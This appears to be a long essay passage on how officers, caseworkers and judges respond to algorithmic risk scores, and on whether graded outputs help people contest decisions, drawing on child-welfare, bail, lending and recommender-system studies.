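The university never attached a threshold to the score, so no score automatically advanced or rejected an applicant. If it had automatically rejected everyone below 6, a difference of one level could have decided a case. The officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and worked in an office that expected them to use their judgement. Any of these conditions could explain the small effect, but the experiment varied only the score, so it can't show which of them did.

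### Scores and mandatory rules in child welfare

In August 2016, workers on the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began seeing a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, which they could use to decide whether to investigate a family. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, the screen also showed a mandatory flag, and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

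*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether workers followed bad advice when a technical fault caused the screen to show some wrong scores. Workers investigated only 66% of flagged cases, even though they needed approval not to investigate. When the flag was wrong, they investigated 57%. They also caught many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the others.

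Workers could disregard a wrong score without knowing the software was faulty, because a worrying phone call might be reason enough to investigate. They could also open the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but couldn't test them separately. The fault also affected some kinds of case more than others, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

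A later analysis with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), helps show what the rule did. After the county introduced the tool, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that met the condition for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. In their main model, the researchers found no stronger link between scores and decisions than before, apart from the jump at the top of the score range.

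The rule seems to have mattered, but the need for a supervisor's approval can't be the whole explanation, because workers investigated the highest-risk cases just as often when the fault hid the flag. Most of those cases still had fairly high scores, which may have been enough to worry the workers.

Workers may have shown some automation bias where the rule made it harder to disagree. They investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. There were only 41 such cases, too few to be sure.

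Workers' discretion also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the algorithm alone would have made it. Workers investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases, a gap of nine percentage points. If the county had investigated the same number of cases but chosen them by score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. However, the gap had also been nine points before the county introduced the tool, so workers' decisions were no more equal with the score than without it. A smaller gap also doesn't show that workers investigated the right families.

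A similar score had much less influence in Douglas County, Colorado, where no rule required any action. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment. Randomly chosen teams could see a score from 1 to 20 after discussing a case. The screen also showed how often children with each score later had to leave home, but the teams talked only about the score.

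When the score matched their opinion, they noted this and moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained why the software was wrong, for example because it relied on old records and did not take the current report into account. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the scale especially unhelpful. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Their teams had already discussed the case when they saw the score, so a borderline result came too late to prompt the closer look that supporters of graded displays hope for. The teams also had to decide whether to investigate, with no option to defer, and a middling score didn't favour either answer.

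### When discretion harms the people affected

In Kentucky, judges' discretion seems to have widened a racial gap. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper by Albright, studied the state's bail reform. As Fogliato and colleagues summarise it, among defendants at low or moderate risk, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The recommendation for these defendants was leniency, so an override meant harsher treatment. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendation more often. The recommendation made judges more lenient on average, but because of these differences it helped white defendants more.

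Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

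Lenient judges release more risky defendants, so it would be unfair to compare judges by how many released defendants miss court or get arrested again. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

When a judge detained a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody could observe how that defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the cases of judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

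"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode recommendations about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, so a court couldn't tell them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested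 for a serious violent crime.

All these judges saw the same kind of report, so the display can't explain why some did better than others. This supports the view that the display isn't decisive, but it is evidence more about judges' skill than about their time or supervision. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant factors, but they didn't test such training.

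Defendants had little influence over these decisions. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant any questions. A judge's freedom to override the algorithm was of little use to a defendant who had a good reason for release but no real chance to present it.

### Separating the display from the conditions

People in these institutions responded to graded advice in very different ways:

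| Setting | Advice on the screen | What the rules attached to it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles | Access to different programmes | Clerks changed just under 1% of profiles |
| Allegheny County | A score from 1 to 20, sometimes with a flag | A supervisor's approval to disregard a flag | Workers investigated 66% of flagged cases |
| Douglas County | A score from 1 to 20 and a percentage | No required action | Teams changed two decisions because of a high score |
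| University admissions | A score from 1 to 10 | No threshold | A higher score had little average effect |
| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation | No duty to follow it | Judges overrode 18% of recommendations |

Adding levels doesn't guarantee that people will use their own judgement. But the table can't show that working conditions matter more than the display, because none of these studies compared a graded display with a binary one. The settings also differ in almost everything else, including the profession, the stakes, the quality of the predictions and what else people knew. Even the two child welfare offices differed in more than the mandatory flag. In Douglas County, teams made the decisions and looked at the score only after a discussion.

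Some changes affect both the advice and the working conditions. Kentucky's recommendation, for example, also changed who might get the blame, so it would be a mistake to attribute its whole effect to the display.

A bank with many branches could separate the effect of working conditions from the effect of the display by varying both in one experiment. At randomly chosen branches, officers would no longer have to write a memo to override the software. Within every branch, randomly chosen officers would see only "approve" or "decline", and the rest would see a four-level scale. One boundary on the scale would fall at the approval threshold, so both displays would contain the same yes-or-no answer.

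The bank would add test files like those described earlier, in which payslips contradict the software. Suppose officers corrected the following shares of wrongful rejections:

| | Approve or decline | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Memo required | 10% | 15% |
| No memo | 40% | 60% |

In this invented result, dropping the memo adds 30 or 45 percentage points, depending on the display, while adding levels to the display adds five points with the memo and 20 without it. Working conditions matter more than the display, and they also determine how useful it is. A bank that tested the new display only under the old memo rule would wrongly conclude that it was hardly worth having.

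The test would also need files in which the software is right, because an officer who overrode everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would need many branches too, since one strict manager can affect every officer in a branch.

Even then, the answer would depend on which changes the bank compared. Dropping a memo might matter more than adding two levels, but giving officers one extra minute per file might matter less. It would be more useful for the bank to know how much each change costs per additional mistake that officers correct.

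## What a graded output changes for the affected person

A rejected loan applicant never sees the officer's screen, so a graded output can help her in only two ways. The bank can treat her file differently because of the score, or it can tell her the score so she can use it. A better-informed officer may make fewer mistakes, which would help applicants on average, but fewer mistakes would not give her more influence over her own case.

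### How close the decision was

Suppose the bank tells her that her estimate was 0.57 and that it approves applicants above 0.60. She can see that a small error might be why she was refused. The mistake in her recorded income would be enough. This helps her decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Huang and Grote make a similar point about a model's uncertainty. They don't consider it an explanation, but they think it could help someone argue for overturning a decision.

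A near miss isn't evidence of a mistake, though people may feel it should count for something. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked people about Kim, a fictional loan applicant turned down by a bank. Some participants learned that Kim would have got the loan by asking for 5% less. One of them thought a human who saw this "would have just let it slide". But if officers approved everyone between 0.57 and 0.60, the threshold would be 0.57, and someone at 0.56 would have the same complaint. The applicant still needs a reason specific to her, such as the wrong income or the new job contract.

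Knowing the score could also discourage people with good cases. An applicant might score 0.12 because the bank's file includes a court judgment against someone else. He may conclude from the low score that he has no chance, even though a large error caused it.

### Fuller review of borderline cases

Grading can also help people who would never appeal. The bank could send every application scored between 0.50 and 0.65 to an officer who has 20 minutes for each one and must phone the applicant. The applicant could then mention her new contract before the bank decides, without knowing her score or writing a letter. As described earlier, some American lenders already have people assess applications in a "gray band".

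Some applicants would be worse off under this arrangement. The bank's rule would have approved everyone between 0.60 and 0.65, but an officer who looks closely at their files may find reasons to decline a few. An applicant at 0.49 gets no extra attention, so the bank has added a second cutoff that people can narrowly miss.

The benefit comes from the extra time and the phone call, and the bank could offer both without a graded display. The software could sort the files by score and show the officer only the word "refer".

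### Cut-offs as policy choices

Once the applicant knows that the threshold is 0.60, she can ask why it isn't 0.55. The threshold that maximises the bank's expected profit is

τ = L / (L + G),

where L is the average loss on a default and G is the average profit on a repaid loan. A loss of $9,000 and a profit of $6,000 give 0.60. But if the bank recovers more from defaulters than it assumed, and the true loss is $7,000, the threshold should be about 0.54. The applicant would then get the loan at 0.57, although nothing in her file or the model has changed.

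She could also object to the formula, since it leaves out the harm a wrongful refusal does to her. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of threshold an ethical decision and accept that people can challenge it even when the bank has followed its own rule. To challenge it, they need to know the bank's reasons. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that explanations should therefore cover the reasoning behind a system's development and use, as well as its outcomes.

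A four-level scale gives people more cut-offs to question. If only borderline applicants get a phone call, the bank should be able to explain why the calls start at 0.50. But a bank can publish its thresholds and still show officers only "approve" or "reject", so this benefit depends more on disclosure than on grading.

People may not think of challenging a cut-off unless someone points it out. In a preliminary study, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a rejected home loan. Nearly half (28) mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI. The explanations participants had seen described weights, similar cases and changes that would have led to approval, but no cut-off. If an applicant did object to the cut-off, the officer reviewing her file might have no authority to change it. A regulator or consumer group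 would be better placed to take up that complaint.

### Authority and blame

A number may look more authoritative than a label. An applicant may be less willing to argue with "0.57", which sounds like a measurement, than with "borderline", which sounds like someone's opinion. The number could also make her more willing to argue, because 0.57 implies that she would probably have repaid. The experiments described earlier, in which numbers pulled people's judgements further than other displays, didn't test how people respond to decisions about themselves. One participant in the Amsterdam study was irritated by a list of risk scores, but one reaction doesn't show which response is more common.

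Leaving out the recommendation can also make it harder to tell who decided. If the software shows "reject" and the officer clicks "decline", the applicant can at least point to the recommendation. If it shows only "57%", the software's supplier can say it merely provided an estimate, the officer can say he applied the bank's threshold, and the bank can say the officer used his own judgement. All three may be partly right. Whether or not the score legally counts as a decision, the applicant needs to know whom to challenge, so a bank that removes the recommendation should tell her who set the threshold and whether the officer was free to depart from it.

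### Unstable predictions far from the threshold

A "borderline" level marks applicants whose scores are close to the threshold, not those whose scores depend heavily on which model the bank chose. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, measure this dependence with the "viable prediction range", which runs from the lowest to the highest estimate that nearly equally good models give one person.

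Compare the applicant with two other invented ones.

| Applicant | Score | Range across equally good models | Label | Fuller review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original applicant | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.64 | Borderline | Yes |
| A self-employed man | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.75 | Weak | No |
| A salaried man | 0.40 | 0.37 to 0.43 | Weak | No |

All the models would reject the salaried man, but at least one would comfortably approve the self-employed man. The display shows "weak" for both men, and showing "40%" instead wouldn't help, because they have the same score. The officer would need to see the range of the models' scores to tell them apart.

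He would also need to know how many of the models approve him, because a single unusual model can make a range look wide. If five of 20 models approve the self-employed man and eight of 20 approve the woman, the models are split more evenly on her decision, even though her range is much narrower.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two sources of such disagreement, which call for different kinds of review. The models give similar estimates for the woman, but the decision is in doubt because those estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. A reviewer should look for facts the models don't use, such as her new contract. The estimates for the self-employed man differ more widely, perhaps because the bank has lent to few people like him, so a reviewer should give his score less weight and ask for other evidence, such as two years of invoices.

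A borderline band would probably include some unstable predictions. In experiments on artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that conflicting estimates were more common for people who were both unusual and close to the boundary between yes and no. They were also more common for minority groups, so a bank that overlooks unstable predictions may do so more often for members of these groups.

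The bank could instead send a file to review whenever its models disagree. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that users who know about a conflict could hand the case to a human expert. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants are borderline, and the models agree about 60 of them but disagree about 100 applicants outside the band. Reviewing every applicant the models disagree about would mean 190 reviews, 90 of them borderline, instead of 150. It would include the self-employed man and leave out the 60 people whose result didn't depend on the choice of model, although some of them may have other reasons to want a review.

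Grading can even create instability that a yes-or-no output doesn't have. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe two models that perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one estimates a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The choice of model wouldn't affect her if a bank used only the yes-or-no answer, but it could if the bank charged more interest at higher risk levels. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) develop a measure of this variation in scores, which earlier measures based on yes-or-no predictions missed, and propose ways to disclose conflicting models to stakeholders.

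### What people think of the process

In their main experiment, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues tested three safeguards on 267 people. Everyone read that a bank had rejected Kim's application for a home or holiday loan. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether a person oversaw the system, and whether Kim could appeal. An appeal meant either submitting new information or having a different person make a new decision. Participants then rated the process on scales from −3 to 3.

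Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, and appeals improved ratings of the procedure. But even with an appeal, participants didn't think that Kim had much say:

| | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Appeal to a new human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

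The human oversight is especially relevant to graded outputs because a bank employee made the final decision only when the system had low confidence. This oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people considered the procedure, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Further analysis suggested that oversight made people rate the procedure as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased.

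This doesn't show that people would dislike a fuller review of their own borderline case. The description didn't specify whether an employee had looked at Kim's file, so participants may have assumed that software alone had rejected it. In their written answers, one participant wanted a human to evaluate cases near the cut-off, and another thought that people rejected by a small margin should be able to renegotiate. In a later study for her thesis, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention did make decisions seem fairer. People's views also depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from.

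Nobody in the Kim experiment saw a score or a level, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer graded outputs. Participants were also judging someone else's rejection and might have been less forgiving of their own.

### Feeling in control of an unchanged outcome

Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or news for people, are a useful comparison because their users are also the people affected. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 161 people different amounts of information and control. Some could manage what data the system collected and how strongly it tailored content to them. Information alone didn't give people a sense of agency, and may have made them feel more powerless than seeing only the results. Information combined with controls increased their sense of agency, particularly when the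 controls directly affected the results.

This suggests that a loan applicant who learns she scored 0.57 but cannot respond might feel worse than one who only reads "declined". Knowing the score would still leave her better informed, and she could take it to an advocate. The comparison is limited because people can change their own recommendations immediately, whereas a loan applicant has to persuade the bank.

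People can also feel more in control without having more influence. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity. Others had one that looked the same but only showed a different random selection. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The researchers found no sign that the fake slider increased this feeling less than the real one did, although both estimates were uncertain.

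The effect on satisfaction was small. An earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues, *The Illusion of Control* (2018), reported that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu and colleagues put that increase at about one point on a seven-point scale, but the largest difference between any two groups in their own experiment was about 0.13 points. Only 28% of their participants with the fake slider used it, and there was little evidence that merely having one made people feel in control. In *Out of control?*, a news experiment with 248 people, settings also increased perceived control, but people rarely used them and were no more satisfied.

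Being offered a choice may still matter in some settings. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all participants the same social media posts but offered half of them the choice to filter out toxic political content. People who had the choice were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people without the option did.

A bank could produce the same kind of feeling by accident. Suppose it adds a page where rejected applicants can see their score, move a slider to try different incomes and write comments. Before the change, 10% of them report having had some influence over the decision, and afterwards 30% do. But nobody reads the comments, and the bank reverses 18 rejections in the period after the change, the same number as before. The page has changed applicants' expectations but has had no effect on the bank's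 decisions. Some applicants may even blame themselves for not using the page well, as users in *The Illusion of Control* often did when the feed didn't match their expectations.

The slider would give applicants real influence only if someone at the bank had to act on the errors they found with it.

### No direct test of successful challenges

No experiment appears to have given affected people either a yes-or-no or a graded output and counted how many then successfully challenged a decision. Studies of officers, judges and physicians can't substitute for one, because they show how people with the power to decide respond to advice, whereas an applicant has to notice a problem, gather evidence and persuade someone else.

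The closest experiment is *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), in which participants could appeal against the school places they received. It varied how places were assigned and the rule for appeals, but not how the result was shown to participants. Each additional opportunity to appeal raised the probability that someone would file at least one appeal by 11 percentage points. Under one rule, every appeal had a 10% chance of success, so participants couldn't improve their chances with better evidence. The experiment can help explain when people appeal, but not whether knowing a score, such as 0.57, would help them win.

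*Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports that access to evidence was strongly associated with success in contesting a decision, among the cases that could be observed. This is some reason to expect that applicants would benefit from seeing their scores. But people with access to evidence may also have had better lawyers or stronger cases, and a score is much weaker evidence than a file that records the wrong income. *Beyond Explanation* also describes appeals in which reviewers have unlimited discretion and no clear criteria for success. In such an appeal, the reviewer would be free to ignore proof that the applicant missed the threshold by 0.03.
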